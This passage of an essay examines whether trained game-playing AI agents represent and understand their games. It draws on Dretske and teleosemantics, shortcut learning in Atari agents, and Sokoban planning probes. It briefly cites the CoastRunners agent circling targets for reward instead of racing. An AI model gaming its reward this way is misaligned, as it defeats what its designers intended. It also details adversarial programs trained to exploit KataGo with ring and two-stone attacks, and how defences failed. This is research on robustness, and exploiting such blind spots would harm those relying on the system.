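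History does affect what we can explain. Lockery and Stich note that a complete map of a rat's brain won't explain why it presses the lever when its identical twin doesn't, because the answer lies in what happened to the two animals. Likewise, the trained network has its ball-tracking unit because tracking the ball increased its reward, while the lucky network's unit has no such explanation. The lucky network's unit could still be about the ball now. Someone who wants to explain only what the unit does during a game has little reason to treat the two networks differently.

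### Whether only learning will do

Jerry Fodor objected that there is no clear point at which learning ends and meaning begins. As Dennett retells it, Fodor wondered whether a whistle blows to end the practice session. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates the problem with a student learning to recognise dogs. Right after training ends, she sees a fox, and it triggers the inner state she has learned to have when she sees a dog. Dretske would call this a mistake. But a fox would have triggered the same state just before training ended, so why not say that she learned to detect dogs or foxes? The natural answer is that the teacher meant dogs, but then the meaning comes from the teacher's intentions.

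Dretske can answer that no fox helped shape the student's state, so foxes don't explain why she has it. Reward can also correct an agent when no teacher has the right category in mind. If the ball-tracking unit had responded to a flashing brick during training, and this had made the paddle miss the ball, the lost points would have weakened that response.

Designers do end training at a definite moment, when they freeze the agent, but they usually choose that moment because of the scores or the cost. It would be odd if the unit began to represent the ball just then. Dretske wrote that a state acquires its meaning "at the very moment" when what it indicates starts to explain behaviour, which need not be the end of training. The unit could also acquire its meaning gradually, because as the weight in the example rises from 0 towards 1, the link between the unit and the ball explains more and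 more of what the agent does.

Dennett argues that if trial and error over a lifetime can give a state a meaning, so can trial and error over the history of a species. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest, although it has never had a chance to learn that the chicks inside them would compete with it for food. The wiring behind this behavior comes from trial and error among its ancestors. Dretske accepted that his theory rules out meaning acquired through evolution, and told Dennett that he didn't think there were any innate concepts or beliefs.

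Machines make that position harder to defend. Programmers can produce a game player by gradually adjusting the weights of one network, or by making many slightly altered copies, keeping the ones that score best and repeating the process. With the second method, the final network may never have learned anything itself, but it has a ball-tracking unit because similar units helped earlier networks score. It would be arbitrary to say that such a unit has a meaning only if gradual adjustment produced it.

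McNamara's *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a reply to Dretske's *Can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), distinguishes between a system acquiring a new state that represents something and an existing state starting to represent something. In the second case, engineers could build a machine with states "destined" to acquire particular meanings once the machine starts to interact with the world.

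The network with typed weights is a good test of this idea. Suppose its values are already correct and its owner lets it continue learning. In the small example, w would be 1, every error would be 0, and the learning rule would change nothing. But the rule would correct the weight if it drifted, so after a while the weight is still there partly because it works. If that is enough to give the weight a meaning, a machine can be built with all its wiring in place and only has to use it successfully for a time.

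### Whether gradient descent is a kind of selection

Theories that treat evolution as a source of meaning belong to a larger family called teleosemantics. These theories hold that what a state represents depends on its function, and most of them define function by history. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes a formula that Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s: the function of X is Z if Z is a result of X's being there, and X is there because it results in Z. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because that is why animals have hearts. A heart too weak to pump still has that function, so these theories can explain how a state could represent something wrongly.

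Wright's formula counts too many things as functions. If a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go, his grip persists because it lets the current through him, so by the formula, letting the current through is the grip's function. Ruth Millikan and others therefore require that a function have a history of selection. On such a theory, a signal in a frog's eye can mean that a fly is near because signals like it helped earlier frogs catch flies. A frog that snaps at a lead pellet has then made a mistake.

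DQN learns by a form of gradient descent, which differs from natural selection in several ways. It changes a single network instead of selecting among competing versions, and its changes are meant to reduce the error, so they aren't random. Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) that these differences don't matter for teleosemantics, because both processes push towards a result and so set a standard for working normally. Coelho Mollo and Millière are more cautious in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They think it is unclear whether training is a form of selection, but following Shea, they suggest that learning may be enough to give inner states meaning even if it isn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Justin Garson would widen the term "selection" to cover cases where some things last longer than others without being copied.

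The label seems less important than the reason a unit is there. In the small example, w is large because the unit's agreement with the ball reduced the error, which is the kind of explanation Wright was looking for. But the explanation has to hold for each unit separately. Some units in a large network may do nothing useful and keep weights close to their random starting values. Such a unit could correlate with something on the screen by chance and still have no function.

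Cojocariu (2026) argues in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’* that teleosemantics became credible by explaining animals that evolution selected for feeding and fleeing, and that it explains much less about systems selected for producing adequate language. The objection is weaker for a game-playing agent. DQN's score depends on whether the paddle hits the ball, much as a frog's meal depends on whether its tongue hits the fly. But a frog that always misses will starve, and nothing comparable happens to a losing agent unless someone changes or deletes it.

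### When two features always go together

Lockery and Stich's main objection is that a state's function doesn't determine exactly what the state represents. They use an example from Dretske. Monarch butterflies taste foul because they store a substance from the milkweed they eat. Viceroy butterflies look like monarchs but are harmless. A bird that has eaten foul monarchs learns to avoid everything that looks like one. The state that causes this avoidance could represent foul-tasting monarchs, all monarchs, or monarchs and viceroys together.

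Under Dretske's rule, the bird's state represents foul-tasting monarchs, because only they taught the bird to stay away. But suppose a rat gets food for only some of its presses in the light. By the same reasoning, its state would represent only the flashes during which a press brought food, although the rat has plainly learned about the light in general. If a state represents everything that triggers it, however, no state can be wrong, so the bird makes no mistake when it avoids a viceroy.

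The same problem arises with trained networks. Suppose that in every frame of training, the ball is also the brightest moving patch on the screen. The learning rule uses only the unit's activity, the agent's estimates and the reward. These numbers are the same whether we describe the unit as tracking the ball or the brightest moving patch, so the record of updates gives no reason to prefer one description over the other. Researchers could test the network with a dim ball and a bright decoy. Such tests matter in practice, since one agent trained on the game *Pong* turned out to follow its opponent's paddle. But they would show only what triggers the unit, not whether it is making a mistake when it follows the decoy.

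The scoring rules in *Breakout* give some reason to think the unit represents the ball rather than the bright patch on the screen. A player scores when the ball hits a brick, and the patch is only a picture of the ball. If a programmer made the ball invisible, its hits would still score, while a decoy patch would score nothing. So following the patch earned points only because the ball was there. Millikan and Karen Neander use similar reasoning about rabbits that freeze when they see a dog. Freezing saves them from dogs, not from things that merely look like dogs. But Nicholas Agar objected that dogs matter to rabbits only because they are predators, so the rabbit's inner state may mean "predator", and the unit in *Breakout* may likewise mean "thing worth hitting".

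This reasoning narrows the choice but doesn't always leave a single answer. The philosopher Karl Bergman suggests accepting that some representations have no fully definite content, and compares this to vagueness. Accepting this seems as reasonable for a ball-tracking unit as it was for the tribe's word "glug".

Human beliefs are often much more precise. Oedipus believed it would be good to marry Jocasta, but not that it would be good to marry his mother, although they were the same woman. Lockery and Stich point out that Dretske's account can't distinguish these beliefs, since whatever indicates Jocasta also indicates his mother. People can even have beliefs about things they can't reliably detect. A man may believe his wife's ring has a diamond in it even if he couldn't tell a diamond from a fake.

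Dretske thought that the main difference between a sea slug and a person is that a person's beliefs belong to a much richer network of beliefs. Such a network might make meanings precise enough to tell apart two thoughts about the same person, for example by connecting Oedipus's thought of Jocasta with "queen of Thebes" and his thought of his mother with "forbidden". A unit that only moves a paddle has no comparable connections, so any meaning that training gives it is probably crude.

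### Estimates of future reward

Rusanen and colleagues argue that most of this debate concerns the wrong kind of state for reinforcement learning. Philosophers have concentrated on "fly detectors", which respond to something already present. Action values and a world model's predictions concern what hasn't happened yet and may never happen, so no object triggers them the way a fly triggers a frog's detector. Rusanen and colleagues add that such states should be judged by the reward they help to bring in, not by how accurately they represent the world.

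This is right about the overall aim of training, but action values can also be wrong. Early in training on the three squares, the value of "right" on the first square was far below the discounted reward that followed, and further learning corrected it. An action value can therefore be accurate or inaccurate, depending on how well it matches the total discounted reward that follows rather than an object on the screen.

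DQN's value output fits Dretske's theory less well for another reason. The rat's state indicated the light first, and learning then gave it control over the paw. In DQN, the output for "left" controls the joystick from the beginning, because the programmers made the agent choose the move with the highest output. Training only makes that output a better indicator of future reward. The designers therefore connected the output to the action, as in the thermostat, while training connected the ball-tracking unit to the output. On Dretske's original account, that unit is a better candidate for having a meaning than the output, which people read as the value of a move.

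### Functions that come from use

Ordinary artefacts get their functions from people's intentions. In *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024), Hurshman argued that the parts of an opaque neural network can't get functions this way, because engineers can't intend a unit to track a ball, for example, if they don't know what the unit does.

A paper for a 2026 conference, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, replies that people can give a part a function without knowing about it. Ancient Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, so forming plates was the minerals' function. A system's "deployment function" is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do, and a part's function is whatever it contributes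 to that. If people use a network to play *Breakout*, and a unit helps by carrying information about the ball, then carrying that information is the unit's function, and the unit misrepresents when it responds to a decoy instead.

On this view, the trained network, the copy and the lucky network all have units that represent the ball as soon as people use the networks to play the game. The paper's main argument is that this view suits researchers who study the insides of networks, because they usually want to know how a part contributes to the system's current job, which may differ from the task it was trained on. For example, a chatbot may have learned to predict the next word, but its users want correct answers.

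But if functions come from use, so does the meaning that depends on them. The unit's intentionality would then be derived, and it could change without any change in the network, as the coin tester's did in Panama. Judging a state's function by use can also give a different answer from judging it by training. Suppose a state in the *CoastRunners* agent tracks the three targets in the lagoon and steers the boat back to them. OpenAI's researchers wanted the boat to race, and the state contributes nothing to racing, so it has no function by their purposes. Yet it is very good at what training set it up to do, and explaining why the boat keeps circling requires looking at that training.

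## Whether an agent that plays well understands its game

A unit in DQN could represent the ball even if the agent as a whole understands very little about *Breakout*. Understanding the game means grasping how the game's parts fit together. Philosophers of knowledge have tried to say what such understanding requires, mostly with people in mind, but we can adapt their answer into a test for machines.

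### Understanding, knowledge and skill

In *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003), Jonathan Kvanvig argued that understanding a subject means grasping how the pieces of information about it explain and support each other. Someone can know the pieces without grasping these connections. In an example from Duncan Pritchard, a child learns from his father that faulty wiring burned their house down. He knows the cause but has no idea how wiring could start a fire.

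Stephen Grimm describes what the child lacks as a grasp of dependencies, meaning how one thing would change if another did. A person who understands the fire can say whether the house would have burned with the power switched off. James Woodward, a philosopher of science, calls these "what-if-things-had-been-different questions", and we can test understanding by asking them.

Catherine Elgin adds, in *True Enough* (2017), that a person can understand a subject through an account that isn't strictly true. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that take up no room, which is false of every real gas, but it shows how pressure depends on temperature and volume. A game player could likewise understand its game through a crude or partly wrong picture, provided the picture gets the important dependencies right.

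Skill differs from both knowledge and understanding. To turn right, a cyclist first steers slightly left, which makes the bicycle lean to the right. Most cyclists do this without knowing it, and few could say what would happen on a bicycle with locked handlebars. Daniel Dennett called this kind of skill "competence without comprehension". One of his examples is the termite mound, an elaborate structure that termites build without a plan. He thought evolution and Turing's work on computers had both shown how much competence is possible without comprehension.

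Dennett thought comprehension was made of many competences and came in degrees. On that view, an agent comprehends little if it wins only under the exact conditions of its training, and more if it keeps winning when those conditions change.

### A test that needs no words

A one-task agent can't answer questions in words, but it can answer some through its actions. Suppose the first of the three squares also has a side exit worth 0.5, and a Q-learning agent and a model-based agent have both learned to earn a perfect score. Someone then shuts a door between the second and third squares. After one bump, the model-based agent can change a single entry in its record, work out that going right now leads nowhere, and take the exit on its next run. The Q-learning agent has only its stored values, so it has to bump into the door repeatedly until those values fall.

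The general test is to change a task without changing its goal and see whether the agent still performs well. The change shouldn't make the task harder, because a lower score on a harder task proves little. It should also be something the agent could ignore or adjust to if it understood what success depends on. Failing such a test is better evidence than passing it, since an agent might pass because its designer trained it on that very change.

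### New goals for Frostbite

An early version of this test kept the game the same but changed the goal. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, discussed the Atari game *Frostbite*, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. Each jump onto a white floe adds a piece to the igloo and turns the floe blue. The player must reach the finished igloo before time runs out, without falling into the water or meeting a bear.

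DQN trained on this game for the equivalent of 924 hours, while a professional games tester practiced for two. DQN's score was still less than 10% of the tester's. Later versions of DQN reached 83% and 96%, but one of them was barely better than random play after its first two hours. Two of the paper's authors watched a two-minute video of an expert and then played for no more than 20 minutes. Their best scores were 7,810 and 6,710, while the tester had averaged 4,335.

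Lake and colleagues then asked the reader to imagine playing *Frostbite* with a different aim:

- get the lowest possible score
- beat a friend, but only just
- finish each level at the last possible moment
- touch every ice floe once and only once
- teach someone else to play as efficiently as possible

People can attempt any of these immediately because they know what the floes, the bear and the clock do, and they can use that knowledge for any goal. DQN would need retraining for each one. Lake and colleagues presented the list as a thought experiment and did not test it on people or machines.

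The example shows how much DQN leaves out, but it isn't quite a fair test of understanding. DQN's only input is the screen, so nobody can tell it a new goal, and even an agent that understood *Frostbite* perfectly would fail under that limit. A better test would keep the goal the same and change the game.

### The Pong agent that followed the wrong paddle

In *Pong*, two players bat a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the other misses. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml et al., 2024) describes agents that play it well by using the position of the opponent's paddle. The game's program moves that paddle down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut because it correlates with success in training but isn't what the task is about.

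Neither the score nor an importance map reveals this. An importance map is a picture that highlights the parts of the screen with the most influence on the agent's choice. The maps for these agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from a player that understood the game. But such a map shows only that something influences the choice, not how the agent uses it.

Researchers discovered the shortcut when they changed the game. In one version, called Lazy Enemy, the opponent's paddle stops moving once it has returned the ball. This should make the game no harder, and the ball is as visible as before. Delfosse and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a common method that adjusts the policy directly instead of learning action values for every move. In *Pong*, the score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, and the first to 21 points wins. The agents averaged 16.0 on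 the ordinary game and −12.6 against the lazy opponent. New agents trained against the lazy opponent from the start averaged 18.1, which shows that agents can learn to play this version well.

The first group of agents had learned that moving with the opponent's paddle wins points, but not that this works only while the opponent follows the ball. That is a dependency in Grimm's sense, and it is fairly central to the game.

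### Easier versions of 17 games

One agent's shortcut could be an oddity. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) looked for the same weakness in 32 altered versions of 17 Atari games. Since the games' source code isn't public, they altered the games by overwriting values in the console's memory during play. Some versions changed only colours, while others removed enemies, stopped traffic or moved an object a few pixels. The team meant most versions to be easier than the original games, or at least no harder.

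The agents included DQN, three agents derived from it, a PPO agent, and IMPALA. IMPALA, a DeepMind system, gathers experience from many copies of the game at once, and here it used a more elaborate network than the others. Almost all the agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original games. With their weights frozen, each played 30 games of every version.

To find out whether the changes were harmless, the team also recruited 160 people online and kept the results of the 128 who completed the study properly. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played the original for 15 minutes, and then played one altered version they had not trained on for 15 minutes.

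These are some of the average scores before and after the change:

| Game and change | People | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Freeway*: all cars stopped | 17.7 → 35.8 | 27 → 0 | 31 → 7.6 | 33 → 35 |
| *Frostbite*: ice floes lined up and still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| *Kangaroo*: monkeys and coconuts removed | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
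| *Breakout*: paddle and ball turned red | 8.4 → 10.3 | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| *Pong*: lazy opponent | −15.2 → −12.2 | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| *Space Invaders*: shields moved three pixels | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man*: different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

The most striking example is *Freeway*, in which the player moves a chicken across a road. With the cars stopped, the player has almost nothing to do but walk. People doubled their scores, but DQN never got across.

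The people were much worse than the agents at most of the original games, so the useful comparison is between changes and not between scores. Blüml and colleagues measured the change relative to random play:

change = [(new score − random score on new version) − (old score − random score on original)] / |old score − random score on original|

In *Pong*, random play scores about −20.6 against both the original opponent and the lazy one. DQN scored 39.6 points above random play on the original and 5.6 above it against the lazy opponent, a fall of 86%. IMPALA's margin over random play fell by 10%. People did about as badly as DQN against the lazy opponent, at 8.4 points above random play, but this was 55% higher than their margin of 5.4 on the original.

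People improved on 13 of the 15 games. Their scores fell slightly in *Bank Heist*, where the altered version added police cars that constantly chased the player, and by about a third in *Ms. Pac-Man*. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the *Ms. Pac-Man* players were tired or had memorised safe routes that didn't work in the new maze. If they had memorised routes, they were relying on a shortcut too, though every agent's score fell further than theirs.

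One agent, IMPALA, still scored above human level on average across the altered games, and it did better than before in *Freeway* when the cars were stopped. But it lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games that people played. It could lose that much and stay above human level because "human level" here means a professional tester's score on the original game, and IMPALA often started far above that. In *Breakout* with a red paddle and ball, it lost three quarters of its points and still scored more than twice the tester's 30.5.

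A second group of agents received information about the objects on the screen instead of raw pixels, or saw the screen with everything except the objects masked out. SCoBots, which chooses its moves with decision trees that use properties of the objects, had the smallest overall drop, 20%. In *Pong*, two of the agents with masked screens still scored 12 against the lazy opponent. But these agents mostly failed when the gameplay changed. On *Frostbite* with still floes, none of them averaged more than 70 points.

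The comparison with people has some weaknesses. Each game had only eight or nine human players, and they always played the altered version last, when they'd had the most practice. They could also keep learning while they played it, whereas the agents could no longer learn. In some games, the change also altered how many points were available. People's scores in *Asterix* rose fifteenfold, but random play scored nine times as much on the new version as on the old one. So the study probably overstates how much people gained from the changes. But these weaknesses do little to explain why agents that had scored thousands of points in *Frostbite* scored almost none once the ice stopped moving.

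The *Kangaroo* result needs a different explanation. The player is a mother kangaroo who must climb to her joey and also earns points for punching monkeys. The agents had come to favour fighting over the rescue, so without the monkeys they could do little of what they had learned. Delfosse and colleagues found that a PPO agent trained from scratch on the version without monkeys and coconuts also scored zero, apparently because it never reached the joey and so was never rewarded for it. One could say that the agents that favoured fighting had learned the wrong goal, which is different from failing to understand the game.

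### Go programs and the ring of stones

Atari agents are fairly simple, and *Pong* is easy to win with a trick. Go programs are better evidence, because they beat every human professional and search through possible continuations before each move. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learned mainly by playing against itself. In Go, players take turns placing stones, and a connected group is captured when the opponent has filled every empty point next to it.

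In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During its search, it could run KataGo's network to predict the replies. Its training took about 14% as much computing as KataGo's.

An early adversary beat KataGo playing without search in 247 of 250 games. It led KataGo to pass, which ended the game when the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. After KataGo's last move, its network predicted on average that it would win by about 134 points, when it was about to lose by 86. A rule that forbade KataGo to pass too early stopped this attack completely.

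Wang and colleagues then repeated the training against KataGo with this rule in place. The new adversary lets KataGo build a large group of stones that forms a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. It won all 1,048 games in which KataGo played without search. Searching with a few thousand visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before a move, makes KataGo much stronger than any human. The adversary still won 97% of games against the ordinary KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 visits. It won 72% of a smaller set of games when KataGo used ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

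The adversary is not a strong Go player, and amateurs beat it. The essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes KataGo losing from positions that a weak human could easily win. Carrying out the attack takes more skill than seeing the danger. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would normally beat any opponent.

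During these games, KataGo's network usually put its chance of winning above 99% until just before the end, often one move before the capture. The search didn't help much because it uses the same network to judge the positions it reaches. The program has the exact rules and can correctly work out the board after any series of moves, but the network then rates a doomed ring as safe.

Whether a group survives depends on the empty points around it and on whether the opponent can fill them, regardless of whether the group is a line, a clump or a ring. A beginner who understands this rule can apply it to a ring without having seen one before. KataGo's network must be using something that gives the same answer as the rule in nearly all ordinary games but a different answer for rings, much as the position of the opponent's paddle matched that of the ball.

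### How the defences fared

To expose KataGo to more rings, its developers began in December 2022 to start 0.08% of its practice games from positions taken from the attack. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version that used only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further, it won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits, again by capturing a ring.

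*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence for longer and tried two more. The team first trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds, each learning to beat the other's latest version. They then tried a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbouring areas, and its developer had suggested that this might be why it misjudges large rings. The team therefore trained a new Go program that uses a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program reached about the level of top human players.

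| Defence | New attack | Adversary's wins | Program's visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 91% | 512 |
| Practice from ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a small group | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring | 81% | 512 |
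| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of the project, reports that the ring attack on the December 2023 version won 27% of games when KataGo had 65,536 visits. The long ring won 81% of games at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096. But Tseng and colleagues found a successful new attack on every defended program, often using a small fraction of the computing used to train it.

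The gift attack exploits a different mistake. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained under that rule, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves the rule forbids. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's collection of games, includes a game that Pelrine won this way by hand.

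Tseng and colleagues note that the different rings look similar to human players and are about equally easy to defend against. A program that had learned why rings are vulnerable should have handled all of them. After nine rounds, their program could beat every ring attack it had trained on but still lost to the next one. They suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself rarely sees positions that neither side knows how to exploit.

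### Whether the tests are fair

A critic could say that many of these changes disrupt an agent's perception, not its understanding. A chess master who loses because someone has painted all the pieces the same colour still understands chess. This is a good reply to some of the results. PPO's score in *Breakout* fell from 391 to 4 when the paddle and ball turned red, but rose slightly, to 413, when all the bricks did. After the first change, the network probably no longer picked out the ball, which tells us little about what it would have done with a ball it could see. The agents that received lists of objects mostly ignored changes of colour, as the critic would predict, but they failed at altered gameplay, where seeing the objects wasn't the problem. Go is an even better test of the critic's argument, because KataGo receives the exact position of every stone and doesn't have to recognise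 the stones in an image.

Another complaint is that people come to a new game with years of other learning. They already know that bears are dangerous and that things fall when nothing holds them up, whereas DQN starts with random weights. Lake and colleagues quote a reviewer who made this point, and they agree. They think people's earlier learning explains their success and that machines would need something similar. Because of this difference, the comparison can't show that people have a better learning method than DQN. But it doesn't affect the claim that people understand *Frostbite* after a quarter of an hour and DQN doesn't after 924 hours, because people can understand a game even if they rely on earlier learning to do so.

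People also have blind spots. In 2008, Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet showed strong chess players a position with a familiar way to win and a shorter, less familiar one. Many players found the familiar win and missed the shorter one. They said they were looking for something better, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the solution they already had. We do not conclude from this that they don't understand chess. People may also have weaknesses that nobody has found, because no one can keep a grandmaster unchanged while playing game after game to look for them.

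This last objection is the strongest, and I take it to show that one failure never settles whether a player understands its game. That depends on how central the missing dependency is and whether the player can repair the gap. A person who loses a ring of stones can see afterwards why it died and will look out for the next one, whatever its size, whereas KataGo needed new training for each variety. KataGo still understands something about Go. In ordinary positions it can predict what would follow from almost any move more accurately than any human can, and by Elgin's standard an account with some falsehoods in it can still amount to understanding. The *Pong* agents are a much clearer case of competence without comprehension, since they lacked the connection between their own paddle and the ball. Researchers can also look for concepts and plans directly inside a network, so behaviour is only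 part of the evidence.

None of this shows that machines in general can't cope with unfamiliar games, because each of these agents had trained on a single game. A general model trained on a wide range of material has earlier learning to draw on when it starts a new game, as a person does and DQN did not.

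## What has been found inside trained agents

Even tests on altered games can leave it unclear whether an agent works out where its moves lead or only reacts to familiar patterns. Evidence from inside the network can show how the agent arrived at a move, and can reveal things its behaviour never shows, such as a winning move the network finds but doesn't play.

### Probes and interventions

When a network processes a screen or a board, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, and passes them on. A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to read a fact from these numbers. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer of DQN registers which side of the paddle the ball is on. She collects the layer's activations g₁, g₂ and so on for thousands of screens, labels each screen "left" or "right", and looks for weights that make the sum

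score = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + w₃g₃ + …

positive when the ball is on the left and negative when it is on the right. She then tests the formula on new screens. The agent's own weights stay fixed throughout.

A probe's high score means little without a comparison. The ball's position is already in the pixels, so a powerful enough probe could learn to compute it. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and train the same kind of probe on the raw input or on a network with random weights. If the probe does much better on the trained network, training has put the information into a form that is easy to read.

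Even if a probe can read the ball's position from an agent's activations, that doesn't show that the agent uses it. Imagine that two units both track the ball, but only the first affects the paddle. A probe would be equally accurate on either unit. To find out which one matters, a researcher has to intervene by changing a unit's activation while the agent plays and watching what happens. Reversing the first unit's activation would send the paddle the wrong way, while reversing the second's would have no effect.

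### A Sokoban agent that plans

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each stands on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push into a corner can make a level impossible, and good players have to think ahead. In 2019, DeepMind researchers introduced DRC, an agent that plays Sokoban very well and solves more levels if it gets extra time before its first move. DRC is model-free, meaning nobody gave it a model of the game to plan with, but it behaves as if it plans.

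In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a DRC agent. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. They trained their agent for 250 million steps on levels with an 8-by-8 grid, four boxes and four targets. Its network has three layers, each an 8-by-8 grid with 32 activations for every square of the board. The network runs through its layers three times before each move.

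The team trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". Because these facts are about the future, the researchers could label a square only after watching the agent finish the level. A probe that read only the 32 activations for a single square had 160 adjustable numbers, too few to solve Sokoban by itself.

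These probes did far better than probes that read the raw board. Giving a probe the eight neighbouring squares as well helped a lot when it read the raw board, but hardly at all when it read the agent's activations. The network therefore seems to store its prediction for a square at the matching place in its own grid.

When the predictions are drawn as arrows on the board, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, sometimes with an arrow missing. Bush and colleagues watched these routes develop during the first moves of a level. Some grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and several could grow at once. In some levels, a direct route appeared first, ran into an obstacle and was replaced by a longer one. In others, the agent switched which box was to go to which target. The researchers also held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels,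 which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation. Over those rounds, the predictions became closer to what the agent later did.

To test whether the agent acts on these routes, the researchers changed them. They built levels with a short way and a long way to the same result, where the agent normally takes the short way. The probe for each answer has 32 weights, and adding them to a square's activations pushes the network towards that answer. The researchers added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the weights for the direction that leads along it. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level the long way. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random numbers of similar size in place of the weights.

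| Layer changed | Agent takes the longer path | With random numbers | Agent pushes the box the longer way | With random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random numbers varied widely from one set to another, so merely disturbing the network can sometimes change the agent's path. But the probe's directions worked much more reliably, especially in the third layer. After an intervention, the arrows on the rest of the board often changed too, which suggests that the agent had formed a new plan and hadn't just taken another path by chance.

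The agent's training history supports the same reading. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps. The better their probes could read a copy's plans, the more additional levels that copy solved when it was given extra time to compute.

The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists mostly of individual examples in which a bad route disappeared. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), which studied the same type of agent, also found plans that influence its moves. These plans change 60% faster when the agent is moving without making progress than during its other steps. But the study concluded that the agent does not make several complete plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. Whether the agent plans therefore depends partly on whether improving a single plan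 counts as planning.

### How the network builds a route

Probes show that a plan is there but not how the network makes it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism from the weights of another DRC agent. The agent's three layers contain 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. In 59 of them, called path channels, the numbers represent routes. For example, a high number on a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

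Routes start as short segments next to boxes and targets. The network applies small blocks of weights at every square, and these copy activity from each square to the next one in the direction of travel. The weights reflect that pushing a box right moves it one square to the right. Walls produce negative numbers, which stop a route from growing. These numbers can also spread back along the route until the whole segment is gone and another route can take its place. When two routes for a box compete, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one is left.

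Although the agent is model-free, Taufeeque and colleagues describe these weights as parts of a transition model, meaning a model of what each action leads to. When they erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. The agent had trained on 10-by-10 boards, but the team used their account of how it works to get it to solve a 40-by-40 level, by making the route-extending weights 1.4 times as large.

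Their results also show why a good probe can be misleading. Changing the channels for the agent's own movement redirected it in 53.2% of attempts, compared with 20.7% for an intervention based on a probe. The probe had given weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan, like the unconnected unit in the *Breakout* example.

The mechanism is also less like human planning than the arrows suggest. The agent loses 0.1 in reward for every step, so it has reason to prefer short routes, and it usually does. But the path channels don't represent a route's length. The agent tends to choose a short route because that route links box and target first, and the researchers could make it take the longer of two routes by exploiting this. Someone who saw only the agent's choices would probably have guessed that it compared the lengths.

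Such interventions also work outside puzzles. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes tests on simulated driving agents, including one trained by reinforcement learning. When researchers changed an agent's internal predictions about the vehicles around it, the agent often adjusted its route or speed accordingly.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

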